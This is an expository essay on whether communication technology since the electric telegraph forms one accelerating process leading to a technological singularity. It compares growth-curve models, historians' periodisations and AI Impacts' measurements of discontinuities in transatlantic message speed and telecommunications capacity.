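# Technological acceleration since the telegraph and the technological singularity

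## The two claims and the growth curves behind them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or short period, after which technological change stops following the patterns of earlier history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published an early version of the idea in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". For decades it was discussed mostly by computer scientists, futurists and novelists, but company heads now discuss it too. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

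People who find a technological singularity plausible often point to the history of communication. For thousands of years, a courier on horseback was the quickest way to send a complex message a long distance. The electric telegraph, the telephone, radio and the internet followed. This history can look like one long acceleration that must be leading somewhere, and that view combines two separate claims.

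The continuity claim is that communication and information technologies since the electric telegraph form one accelerating process. The singularity claim is that technological change reaches, or has already reached, a point or short period after which earlier patterns no longer hold. (What that amounts to depends on the definition, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine of them.)

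Either claim can be true without the other. Everything from the telegraph to the chatbot could be one accelerating process that reaches a limit later this century and levels off gently. The continuity claim would then be true of the history so far, but there might never be a singularity. Even without a limit, a singularity need not occur, because some curves accelerate forever and still have a finite value at every date.

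Sandberg also describes the opposite case, a "linear takeover" based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human ability stays constant while machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low start. For a long time hardly anyone notices, because people are poor at distinguishing between levels of ability below the human one. Machine ability then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising. This could end the old patterns of history quite abruptly without any acceleration, and the telegraph plays no part in it.

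Someone can hold both claims only if the continuity claim stops at the date of the singularity. In the same month that Altman announced the singularity, he described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which comes close to calling continuity a singularity.

### The technologies in order

| Date | Technology |
|---|---|
| 1790s | Optical telegraph (towers with movable arms, read by telescope) |
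| 1837–1844 | Electric telegraph |
| 1866 | First lasting Atlantic telegraph cable |
| 1876 | Telephone |
| 1895–1901 | Radio |
| 1940s | Electronic computer |
| 1958–1959 | Integrated circuit (many components on one chip) |
| 1969–1989 | Internet, from the ARPANET network to the proposal for the Web |
| 2018–2022 | Large language models, from the first GPT to ChatGPT |

These dates are less firm than they look. A list of landmarks from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for the field, dates the first electric telegraph to 1837, while the ITU's longer historical overview dates the first commercial service, in London, to 1839. Samuel Morse sent his message from Washington to Baltimore on 24 May 1844, and the Library of Congress presents the paper tape in *Invention of the Telegraph*. An Atlantic cable of 1858 preceded the one of 1866 but failed within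 weeks. The two ITU chronologies give different years for the first human voice on radio, 1900 and 1902.

### What a periodisation is

Anyone who calls these nine entries one process, or draws a line across the list at 2026, is dividing history into periods, a practice called periodisation. Shaw (2023), in *Periodization*, defines it as dividing time in order to describe it, and adds that any process can be divided this way. Making a division is therefore not evidence of anything, so each boundary needs a stated reason.

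One standard for dividing history into periods comes from the philosopher James Griesemer, whose work on how biologists divide up an organism's development Shaw summarises. For Griesemer, a period is a stretch of time that a single causal model can explain, and a boundary belongs where the explanation has to change. This standard makes both claims checkable. The continuity claim becomes the claim that one explanation covers everything from Morse to language models, and the singularity claim becomes the claim that the explanation fails at some date.

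The boundaries between technologies still depend on the purpose of the classification. In 1880 Britain's High Court ruled that a telephone was a telegraph and a telephone call a telegram, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's timeline *Selected landmarks in The History of TELECOMMUNICATIONS*. Private telephone companies therefore needed a licence from the Postmaster General, and the two technologies counted as one for licensing purposes. Their signals, however, were very different. Émile Baudot's telegraph code of 1874 represented each letter by five on-or-off units, much as a computer would, while the telephone carried a continuously varying current. A classification by signal type would group the telegraph with the internet and separate both from the early telephone.

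Historians have argued over whether to divide the past at all. The medievalist Jacques Le Goff held that doing so is never "a neutral or innocent act", a line quoted at the head of Woolf's *Periodization: a Defence*. He nonetheless thought periods indispensable, because without them the past is an endless series of events. Green (1995), in *Periodizing world history*, traces the choice of periods to the historian's priorities and theory of change. The historian Reinhart Koselleck's objection is more radical. He thought of historical time as layers, each with its own rhythm and speed. If Koselleck is right, telegraphy and computing might be overlapping processes running at different rates, and there would be no single point where the new period starts.

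The historian Marc Bloch, whom Shaw quotes, warned against the "false precision" of using political events as boundaries. The same caution applies to inventions. The change in how people communicated has no exact date, even though Morse's message can be dated to the day. An argument that works only if the process began in 1844 rather than 1837 relies on precision that the history does not have.

### Six growth curves

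Arguments about acceleration concern the shape of a curve, and most involve one or more of six shapes. In the table, each quantity starts at 1 in 1840, and *t* is the year. The numbers are invented to help compare the curves.

| Curve | How it grows | Formula | 1900 | 1960 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 1 every ten years | 1 + (t − 1840)/10 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Exponential | Doubles every ten years | 2^((t − 1840)/10) | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
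| Double exponential | One doubling in the first thirty years, two in the next thirty, then four, eight and so on | 2^(2^((t − 1840)/30) − 1) | 8 | 32,768 | about 9 × 10^18 |
| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes half the time left before 2026 | 186/(2026 − t) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 31 |
| Logistic | Starts by doubling about every ten years, under a ceiling of 1,000 | 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−(t − 1840)/10)) | 60 | 804 | 996 |
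| Piecewise exponential | Doubles every thirty years until 1900, then every ten | 2^((t − 1840)/30), then 4 × 2^((t − 1900)/10) | 4 | 256 | 16,384 |

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, and in exponential growth it stays constant. A quantity that doubles every ten years doubles six times from 1840 to 1900, so it grows 64-fold. Dividing 70 by the doubling time in years gives the approximate growth rate in per cent, so a ten-year doubling time means about 7 per cent a year.

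The hyperbola, by contrast, doubles whenever the time remaining before an end date halves. Its general formula is C/(T − t), where C is a constant, T is the end date and t is the current date. With an end date of 2026, the doubling that begins in 1826 takes 100 years, the one that begins in 1926 takes 50, and the one that begins in 1976 takes 25. The intervals 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2026 and the formula goes to infinity at that date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

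The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same arithmetic in 1985, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and machines then do the research that produces each later doubling. Because the machines are twice as fast each time, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total time approaches a limit of four years.

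A curve that is heading for infinity can be the lowest on the chart for well over a century. The hyperbola in the table doesn't catch up with the straight line until 2016, and with these numbers it passes the exponential only about four hours before its end date.

### What "faster and faster" can mean

"Faster and faster" can describe two different kinds of growth. The exponential in the table adds 1 unit during the 1840s and 32 during the 1890s, so it speeds up in units per year, but its percentage growth rate is the same in both decades. The double exponential and the hyperbola are superexponential, meaning that their percentage growth rates rise and their doubling times shrink. In the strict sense, acceleration means a rising percentage rate, so a steady exponential does not accelerate.

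A common model makes it look as though acceleration in this sense must lead to a singularity. In this model, the rate of growth of a quantity *x* is proportional to *x* raised to some power *r*. Growth is linear when *r* is 0 and exponential when *r* is 1. When *r* is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) solves the equation for powers of the form (n + 1)/n. Starting from 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, where *t* is now the time elapsed, and it reaches infinity at t = n. A power of 2 puts the singularity at time 1, and a power of 1.01 puts it at time 100. Moravec says he was surprised that setting the power to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

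Ord shows that the result comes from the choice of model. If the growth rate is proportional to *x* times the logarithm of *x*, growth is doubly exponential: the doubling time keeps shrinking forever, but the quantity is finite at every date. The same is true of something that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continues, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which can be mistaken for a hyperbola but has no end date. So even a well-measured acceleration since the telegraph would not prove the singularity claim.

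The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. Chess computers have improved in roughly a straight line when measured by Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, but Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. A finite-time singularity usually remains when the units change, because if a quantity goes to infinity in 2026, so does its logarithm. But it can still be harmless. A machine's average time between failures goes to infinity when the machine stops failing, which on a scale of reliability is only a rise to 100 per cent.

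Hardly anyone who uses these formulas expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord treats the end date much as physicists treat singularities in their models, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then, and Sandberg cites similar reasoning. So "the curve ends in 2026" means only that the formula must stop describing the world by then. The change could be an upheaval or simply a slowdown.

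### Where the curves look alike

The logistic curve is the standard picture of a slowdown, but early on nobody can tell it from an exponential. In 1880 the exponential in the table stands at 16 and the logistic at 15.8. The logistic's growth rate has been falling since 1840, but only from 6.92 to 6.82 per cent a year, and few historical measurements are precise enough to detect that. The gap between the two curves is roughly the share of the ceiling already used up, here about 1.5 per cent. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the gap in 1880 would almost disappear. Early data are therefore almost no help in working out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. The logistic's yearly increase keeps growing until about 1940, when the curve reaches half its ceiling, and the levelling-off becomes obvious only after that.

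Sandberg notes that growth in anything that needs matter or energy must eventually slow down, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Knowledge might have no upper limit, or the universe might contain only so many useful facts, each harder to find than the one before. Ord adds that hyperbolic growth can also level off, so a good fit to a hyperbola does not rule out a ceiling.

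The hyperbola and the piecewise exponential are the hardest pair to tell apart. A hyperbola that equals 1 in 1826 and has its singularity in 2026 reaches 2 in 1926, 4 in 1976 and 8 in 2001. Three exponentials joined end to end, with doubling times of 100, 50 and 25 years and breaks in 1926 and 1976, pass through the same four points, and the two curves never differ by more than about 6 per cent between 1826 and 2001. The hyperbola describes a single accelerating process, while the piecewise exponential describes three processes with constant growth rates and needs a separate explanation for each break. If the last exponential continues, it reaches 16 in 2026, when the hyperbola goes to infinity.

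## Choosing a starting date: the case for the telegraph and for other dates

The starting date needs an explanation, as the breaks in a piecewise curve do, and it also affects what the data can show. The telegraph made messages so much faster that a series beginning just before it has its largest step at the start, and the following century looks slow by comparison. A series beginning just after it omits that step.

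Historians have used at least four criteria for the boundary, and the criteria lead to different dates.

| Criterion | Where the boundary falls | Dates proposed |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Where people can first do something that was impossible before | 1790s, 1844, 1970s |
| New system of control | Where organisations find a new way to coordinate goods, machines and people | 1830s to 1880s |
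| Change in growth | Where the long-run growth of the economy shifts | 1750, 1870 |
| Change in experience | Where people begin to feel that their own time is unlike the past | 1750–1850, 1844 |

### Messages without messengers

The media scholar James Carey (1983) opens *Technology and Ideology* with a passage in which the historian Henry Adams dates the end of old Boston to May 1844. Adams's three signs of the change were the railway to Albany, the first Cunard steamers in the bay, and the telegraph messages about that year's presidential nominations. The first two concern transport, and Cunard's steamers had been calling at Boston since 1840. The passage is good evidence of how the change felt, but its date is an example of the false precision that Bloch warned about.

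Carey's case for the telegraph is that it separated communication from transport. Until then a message travelled only as fast as the person, horse or train that carried it, and people used the word "communication" for roads and canals as well as for letters. The telegraph reached the American West Coast eight years before the transcontinental railway.

Because telegraph messages travelled faster than trains, railways could use them to control trains. The Boston and Worcester Railroad used to keep horses every five miles along its line so that riders could warn drivers of a coming collision. Railways began to dispatch trains by telegraph in England in 1844 and in the United States in 1849. Carey considers the fundamental discovery to be that information can move ahead of physical things and direct them from a distance.

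Commodity markets are Carey's main example of what followed. In the early nineteenth century, wheat could have quite different prices in Cincinnati and St Louis, and merchants profited by buying where it was cheap and selling where it was expensive. The telegraph brought prices in different places closer together, which left less profit in this trade. Traders turned to price differences over time, buying and selling grain for delivery months ahead. Because nobody can inspect a crop that has not arrived, they had to sort grain into standard grades. They exchanged warehouse receipts while the wheat stayed where it was. Chicago's commodity exchange opened in 1848, the year the telegraph reached the city.

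Judging by the figures, however, canals and roads deserve a good deal of the credit. Carey cites the economic historian Arthur Cole, whose measure of monthly price gaps between American cities fell by more than two-thirds from 1816–1830 to 1830–1842, before the country had an electric telegraph. In the 1820s a disturbance in eastern markets took two years to affect prices in Cincinnati. By 1840, before Morse sent his message, it took four months, and by 1857 the effect was immediate. Carey concedes that nobody has good before-and-after measurements, and that trading in future deliveries also had predecessors. The East India Company was trading warrants, which transferred ownership of goods without moving them, in 1733. Cotton merchants later sold cargoes that were still at sea, because the news and samples came by steamer, which was faster than the sailing ships carrying the cotton.

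The effect on clocks came much later. American towns set noon by the sun, so Michigan had twenty-seven local times, and the railways used fifty-eight. On 18 November 1883 the railways switched to four standard time zones. A telegraph line connected Chicago to an observatory in Pennsylvania, and the city's railway clocks stopped at noon for nine minutes and thirty-two seconds to match the new time. Even if the telegraph caused everything Carey attributes to it, the effects were spread over four decades.

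Even the separation of messages from transport predates Morse. Claude Chappe's towers were passing signals across revolutionary France in the 1790s, and a similar line linked Martha's Vineyard with Boston from 1800. Carey admits this but calls the electric telegraph the "decisive" separation and the towers premonitions of it. His reply has some merit. Towers were useless in fog, and Chappe's network worked mainly for the state, whereas electric lines carried market prices for anyone who could pay. Electric lines also spread very quickly, and by 1852 the United States had over 23,000 miles of them, according to *Media and the American Mind* (Czitrom, 1982). But this argument relies on scale rather than capability, and scale grew gradually, so it gives no exact starting date. A boundary based on capability belongs in the 1790s and one based on scale belongs around 1850, so neither supports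 choosing 1844, the year of Morse's famous demonstration.

### The electric age and the Victorian internet

Czitrom, a historian of American media, starts with the telegraph for Carey's reason and also because it opened the age of electronic media. The Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan developed this second point. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he treated tools as extensions of the body, and electric media from the telegraph onwards as an extension of the nervous system. He argued that machines had scattered people and tasks, and that electric speed was drawing them together again into a "global village". On this view, the telegraph and the computer belong to the same age because both work at electric speed.

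It is hard to say what evidence would count against such a claim. McLuhan's images were also over a century old. Morse wrote in 1838 that telegraph lines would spread like nerves and make "one neighborhood of the whole country", and Czitrom notes that Morse was then seeking money from Congress. Morse and McLuhan may have noticed the same real feature of electric communication, or McLuhan's theory may be partly based on Morse's sales talk.

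Williams (1974), in *Television*, questions more generally whether it makes sense to call any technology a cause. Czitrom's account of the news business gives that doubt some support. The cheap "penny papers" of the 1830s were already using chartered steamboats, horse expresses and carrier pigeons to compete for fresh news. When the telegraph came, they were among its best customers. James Gordon Bennett boasted that his *New York Herald* had printed 79,000 words of telegraphed news in the first week of 1848, at a cost of $12,381, or about 16 cents a word. The telegraph changed newspapers, but their demand for faster news came first and helped to pay for the lines.

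The British journalist Tom Standage gave the continuity claim its most popular form in *The Victorian Internet* (1998). The *Los Angeles Times* review *dot-dash* (1999) lists the parallels: businesses took up both networks eagerly, swindlers exploited them, insiders developed a jargon, enthusiasts expected them to solve the world's problems, and strangers fell in love over them. Standage also thinks the telegraph was the bigger change, because it made rapid communication across the globe possible, while the internet improved on something people could already do. That supports an early starting date, but it is hard to reconcile with acceleration, since the bigger change would then have come first.

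The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer argues that lovers and crooks also used the post and the newspapers, so the parallels reflect what people want from any medium and don't establish a special connection between these two. *19th-century cyberspace*, the review in *Times Higher Education*, calls the parallels valid but superficial, and *The Independent*'s reviewer calls the book back-to-front history.

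"Back-to-front" fairly describes a problem that goes well beyond Standage. A historian who looks for forerunners of the internet will find the telegraph but pass over the penny post, which mattered enormously to Victorians but has no obvious descendant online. A history built only from forerunners will always seem to have a direction. In another essay, *Space, Time, and Communications*, Carey complains that Americans habitually tell the history of communication technology as a story of ever-growing knowledge and freedom, from literacy to the latest computing gadget. The opposite habit exists too. Fyfe (2024) observes in *Digital Victorians* that new media, almost by definition, encourage people to see neat breaks between technological eras.

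Tracing the internet's origins back to the telegraph is still legitimate history, but it explains only where the internet came from. To find out whether communication as a whole sped up, a historian also has to count the technologies that died out, and should decide what to include before looking at what each technology led to. A usable rule would be to include every means of sending a message across a country, rather than only those that led to the internet.

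### Steam and the crisis of control

Carey's railway example suggests a different starting point, because the trains came before the telegraph that controlled them. The sociologist James Beniger (1986) builds a theory on this sequence in *The Control Revolution*. He defines control as purposive influence towards a goal fixed in advance. It requires information processing, to compare current conditions with the goal, and communication, to send instructions. Fairly simple arrangements were enough while economies ran at the pace of people and animals. Steam then made factories and transport too fast for unaided people to manage, which created what Beniger calls a crisis of control.

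It appeared first on the railways. Early American lines mostly had a single track, and trains ran at up to thirty miles an hour, so head-on collisions were a constant danger. Some long, quiet lines ran every train in one direction one day and in the other the next. On shorter, busier lines, a train had to wait at a midpoint siding until the oncoming train passed. Railways later gave each conductor a watch synchronised with all the others on the line, a precise timetable and detailed rules for delays and breakdowns.

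None of this required electricity, and Beniger counts much of it as information technology. He also counts bureaucracy and "rationalization", by which he means ignoring or destroying information so that the rest is easier to process. For example, a buyer who knows the grade of a batch of wheat can ignore which farm it came from.

The telegraph is therefore part of the response to an older change. Griesemer's standard of one causal model per period puts the boundary at the arrival of industrial steam power. According to Cosma Shalizi's 1995 review of *The Control Revolution*, modern information technology began to take shape in the 1830s with the railways and took off after 1880, and the economy has been in essentially the same phase since 1920. The information society existed before computers, and in the book's preface Beniger calls them "merely the latest installment".

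This is probably the best argument there is for continuity, since it offers one explanation for both the telegraph and the microchip. It gives much less support to acceleration. Beniger points out that virtually all the basic communication technologies of the 1980s arrived within a single lifetime, from photography and telegraphy in the 1830s to television in 1923. On that reckoning the following sixty years added very little that was equally basic. (The list covers communication technologies, so the electronic computer is not on it.)

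Shalizi admires Beniger's book but notes that it is almost entirely about the United States, contains little about the military, and does not discuss computerisation in detail. The last gap matters most here because a defender of the continuity claim needs to show that the computer continued an old process rather than beginning a new one, and Beniger offers the least evidence on that point.

### 1870, five surges and the 1970s

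Economic historians tend to look for the date at which growth changed. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, divides the modern era in two. The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which the human world is likely to grow. Before 1800, DeLong says, an economy at the end of a century looked much as it had at the beginning, so economic history needed a scope of 500 years or so to have anything to describe. (The title refers to Shalizi's view that the industrial era was itself the singularity.)

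DeLong's later book, *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), attributes the 1870 boundary to the arrival of the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and cheap global transport and communication, which together made invention routine. By DeLong's admittedly crude estimate, the world's stock of useful technology grew by about 0.45 per cent a year in the century before 1870 and by about 2.1 per cent a year afterwards, which cut the doubling time from roughly 155 years to 33. Morse's line was already twenty-six years old in 1870, so the telegraph was part of the preparation for the faster growth. With a steady rate on each side of 1870, the growth is piecewise exponential.

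In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes five surges of development, each with a symbolic opening event: Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. In each surge, speculative investment first funds new infrastructure. A financial crash usually follows, and then a longer phase in which the technology spreads through the economy. None of the five surges opens with the telegraph, which developed alongside the railways in the second and spread worldwide in the third.

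The intervals between Perez's dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. The first three get shorter, as they would if change were accelerating toward a singularity, but the fourth is the longest. The exact numbers are weak evidence, because there are only four intervals and Perez chose the opening events as symbols. Still, her theory describes a repeating cycle, which can continue indefinitely without getting shorter.

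The sociologist Manuel Castells places the great divide in the 1970s, the decade in which Perez's fifth surge begins. In *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996), he grants that knowledge and information mattered in earlier economies, but argues that people now began applying knowledge to the devices that generate knowledge and process information, so that each round of innovation fed the next. Computers show this feedback much more than the telegraph did, since engineers use them to design better computers.

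Beniger and Castells disagree about whether the microprocessor began a new period in 1971. If Beniger is right that information technology grew out of the need to manage fast flows of goods, nothing fundamental changed that year. If Castells is right that it grew because it helps to improve itself, the telegraph and the telephone belong to an earlier era, and no continuous process runs from Morse to the present. Beniger's account fits the railways and the punched-card census better, and Castells's fits the chip industry better, which suggests that a single explanation may not cover the whole span.

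All these dates except DeLong's rely heavily on inventions and opening events. The historian David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) objects to this practice, arguing that histories of technology are mostly histories of invention and place a technology decades before most people used it. They also drop old technologies too early. The German army of the Second World War, for example, still depended heavily on horses. Some communication technologies took especially long to come into common use. The Scottish inventor Alexander Bain patented a way of sending images by telegraph in 1843, a year before Morse's demonstration, but fax machines became common in offices only in the 1980s. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa's *What Is Social Acceleration?* (2013) quotes a count of 174 years between the typewriter's invention in 1714 and its commercial success.

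Invention dates are the right ones for studying what people could do, and dates of widespread use are right for studying how they lived. Edgerton's objection defeats only arguments that use one kind of date to answer the other question, for instance by taking 1844 as the year when daily life changed. Carey himself says that merchants, governments and armies felt the telegraph's effects first.

### Acceleration as an experience

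People felt that history was speeding up well before the electric telegraph. Koselleck made this feeling a subject of research, most famously in the essays of *Futures Past* (1985; German original 1979). One of them, *Modernity and Planes of Historicity*, starts with Albrecht Altdorfer's 1529 painting of the battle of Issus, which Alexander the Great had won in 333 BC. Altdorfer made the ancient Persians look like the Turks who besieged Vienna the year he painted it. The eighteen centuries in between made no great difference to him. When the critic Friedrich Schlegel saw the picture nearly three hundred years later, he admired it as the work of a vanished age. Koselleck concludes that more time, or a different kind of time, had passed for Schlegel in those three centuries than for Altdorfer in the eighteen since the battle.

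In between, according to Koselleck, Europeans had stopped expecting the future to resemble the past. He explains in *The Temporalisation of Concepts* that "progress" took on a new meaning, which included an open future. In 1793, for example, Robespierre told the French that it was their duty to hasten the advance of reason. Koselleck called this transition the *Sattelzeit*, or saddle period, which the historian Elías Palti dates from 1750 to 1850.

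By this criterion, the electric telegraph came near the end of the change, so it cannot have started it. People may even have seen the telegraph as proof of an acceleration they already believed in. Czitrom reports that about 15,000 New Yorkers marched on 1 September 1858 to celebrate the short-lived first Atlantic cable, even though Queen Victoria's greeting had taken sixteen and a half hours to come through.

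Koselleck relied largely on what educated Europeans wrote, so his evidence dates a change in their ideas but shows little about how fast anything moved. Historians also dispute the period itself. Palti accuses Koselleck of blurring the eighteenth century's idea of progress with the nineteenth century's idea of evolution. Angster (2024), in *'Sattelzeit'*, argues that the term does not define a real epoch. In her view, Koselleck meant it as a tool for studying concepts, but West German historians of the 1970s simplified it, and it is now mainly evidence of how those historians thought.

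### Three kinds of acceleration

Much writing about acceleration fails to distinguish faster machines from the feeling of being rushed. Rosa, who draws on Koselleck, tries to prevent this confusion by separating three kinds of acceleration. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of goal-directed processes such as transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change is a rise in the rate at which jobs, families, habits and institutions change. The acceleration of the pace of life is a rise in the number of things people do or experience in a day or a year.

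Rosa defines acceleration generally as an increase in quantity per unit of time, which is a looser criterion than a rising percentage growth rate. By his definition, a network that each year carries ten more messages an hour than the year before is accelerating, although its growth is linear and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Evidence of acceleration in Rosa's sense is therefore not necessarily evidence of a superexponential curve.

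The three kinds can occur separately. Processors can become faster without changing how people live. A political party that rewrites its programme every two years instead of every four is changing faster, even with no new machine involved. Social change accelerates only when upheavals follow one another at shorter and shorter intervals, so a single upheaval, however large, is not acceleration.

Technical acceleration should make life slower. Suppose somebody spends two hours a day writing ten letters, at twelve minutes each. Email halves the time per message, so ten messages now take one hour and leave an hour free. The writer ends up busier only if the number of messages more than doubles; thirty emails, for example, take three hours. The pace of life rises when the quantity of activity grows faster than the speed of doing it. Rosa stresses that the technology does not guarantee such growth,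 since being able to send a message faster gives nobody a reason to send more.

Time-use studies partly fit the arithmetic. An American survey of 2,406 people in 1975 found that owners of washing machines spent four more minutes a day at home than non-owners, owners of dishwashers spent one more minute, and owners of vacuum cleaners spent one minute less. Car owners travelled further than non-owners in about the same total time. Because the survey compares owners with non-owners, it can't rule out that larger households buy more appliances. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, who studied such data, concluded that extra activity and saved time roughly cancel out, which would leave the pace of life unchanged. Rosa replies that people also cut out pauses and do several things at once, which time-use studies have trouble recording.

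Social change is harder still to measure. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the internet took about four to reach 50 million connections. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen asks whether anyone can still doubt that change accelerated in the twentieth century. Rosa thinks the doubt is reasonable, because sociologists have never agreed on what social change is or which innovations count as fundamental. He proposes measuring the length of the "present", the period during which past experience remains a reliable guide to what to expect. If that period gets shorter, social change is accelerating.

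In the philosopher Bart Zantvoort's summary, Rosa divides the history of work into three periods, none of them defined by the telegraph. Until about 1800, occupations passed from father to son and change took several generations. From 1800 to about 1970, each man chose an occupation and usually kept it for life. Since then, people have changed jobs, and even professions, several times within one working life. Castells also places a boundary at 1970, but for an entirely different reason.

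Rosa believes that the three kinds of acceleration drive one another in modern societies. In the introduction to Rosa's *Social Acceleration* (2013), Jonathan Trejo-Mathys explains that new technology speeds up social change, social change makes daily life more hurried, and hurried people demand technology that saves time. Each kind of acceleration also has its own external cause. Competition rewards firms that produce faster, the division of labour creates more areas in which change can happen, and a secular culture encourages people to fit as many experiences as possible into one life.

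If the loop works as described, it gives the continuity claim a mechanism, which it badly needs. But each causal link needs its own evidence. Trejo-Mathys writes that faster social change "unavoidably" raises the pace of life, whereas Rosa calls this an obvious reaction but not a necessary one. Hurried people can also respond by doing less. And a loop doesn't have to produce runaway acceleration. If each circuit adds half as much speed as the one before, society keeps accelerating forever in Rosa's sense, but the total gain never reaches twice that of the first circuit.

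## Choosing what to measure: speed, capacity, price and adoption

The telegraph looks like a sharp break when measured by message speed, but not when measured by capacity. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends for sudden progress. It found ten clear jumps that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress, and two of them came from telegraph cables that cut the time for a short message to cross the Atlantic. It found no jump worth even ten years in the capacity of the best telecommunication links, although that data starts in 1840 and so covers the same years.

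### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in progress, or discontinuity, as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate minus the number it actually took. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. For a quantity that had been doubling every ten years, a sudden eightfold rise is three doublings, so the discontinuity is 30 years minus the time the rise actually took.

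The result depends on the old trend as much as on the new invention. The same eightfold rise would count as 300 years if the quantity had been doubling only once a century, so a very large figure can mean that the quantity had been growing very slowly before.

Researchers also have to decide what the old trend was. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly have another shape, and it generally recognises a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. Its collection can't show how common jumps are in general, because it searched for them, starting with technologies that people had suggested as likely examples.

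### Message speed across the Atlantic

The transatlantic cable of 1858 sped up a 140-character message by an amount equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. The gain from the 1866 cable equalled 1,335 years. Before the cables, news crossed by ship, and ships had been getting faster only slowly. The two figures quantify Carey's argument that the telegraph separated communication from transport.

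Measured progress depends on the length of the message, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its choice of 140 characters is somewhat arbitrary. The 1858 cable needed about ten minutes a word, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, as AI Impacts notes in its project overview. Operators of the 1866 cable began at about eight words a minute. A ship with a ten-day passage would have been faster only for a message of more than 115,000 words, the length of a long novel. A researcher who chose a 1,400-word newspaper dispatch would therefore find no progress in 1858 and the whole jump in 1866.

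Measuring speed across an ocean can also make progress look more sudden. Telegraph lines had carried messages overland since the 1840s, but they couldn't affect a transatlantic record until a cable crossed the ocean, so years of progress on land entered the series all at once. The same thing happened in aviation. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. The first aeroplane to make the crossing without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped. On land, the electric telegraph's advantage was smaller from the start because Chappe's towers could already send messages faster than a horse could carry them.

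AI Impacts took the speeds from various online sources and warns that it has not thoroughly vetted them. There was certainly a jump, since errors in the data could not plausibly explain a drop from over a week by ship to a few minutes. But the difference between 2,085 and 1,335 years deserves little weight.

### Capacity and the arrival of optical fibre

Engineers often rate a link by its bandwidth-distance product, which is its data rate multiplied by the distance a signal can travel before a repeater has to regenerate it. The optics researcher Govind Agrawal charted this product for the main technologies from 1840 to 2015. The product rose by a factor of about 10^18, which is sixty doublings, or one every three years on average.

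Agrawal reads the chart as two exponential stretches, with a break around 1977 when optical fibre arrived. On that reading, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) counts fibre as a 27-year jump, and two or three later systems may also count as jumps. But AI Impacts thought a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, fitted better. On that trend, fibre arrived roughly on schedule and no jump in the series exceeds ten years.

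So the same data points support either one accelerating process since the telegraph or two steady processes with a break between them, and choosing between these requires a formal test. AI Impacts usually prefers lines and plain exponentials. Its departure from that preference here may well have been right, but it made the jump disappear.

The gaps in the chart may account for much of the 27 years, because Agrawal plots broad types of system and leaves out small improvements. The most advanced coaxial cable, the electrical technology that fibre replaced, entered service in 1975. It carried 274 megabits a second and needed a repeater about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre systems, available in 1980, carried only 45 megabits a second but could go ten kilometres between repeaters. Multiplying speed by the distance between repeaters gives 274 for the cable and 450 for fibre, a rise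 of 64 per cent in five years. AI Impacts estimates earlier growth at about 11 per cent a year, or 69 per cent over five years, so by this comparison fibre arrived almost exactly on trend.

The arrival of fibre changed the growth rate of performance much more than it raised performance immediately. In laboratory experiments, the bandwidth-distance product of fibre roughly doubled every year until 2000. A search for jumps in performance alone can easily miss this kind of change.

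According to a January 2023 note at the top of the telecommunications study, the page contains uncorrected errors. AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect its conclusion that there were no discontinuities. Since the note does not identify the errors, the exact figure of 27 years is less trustworthy than the general pattern.

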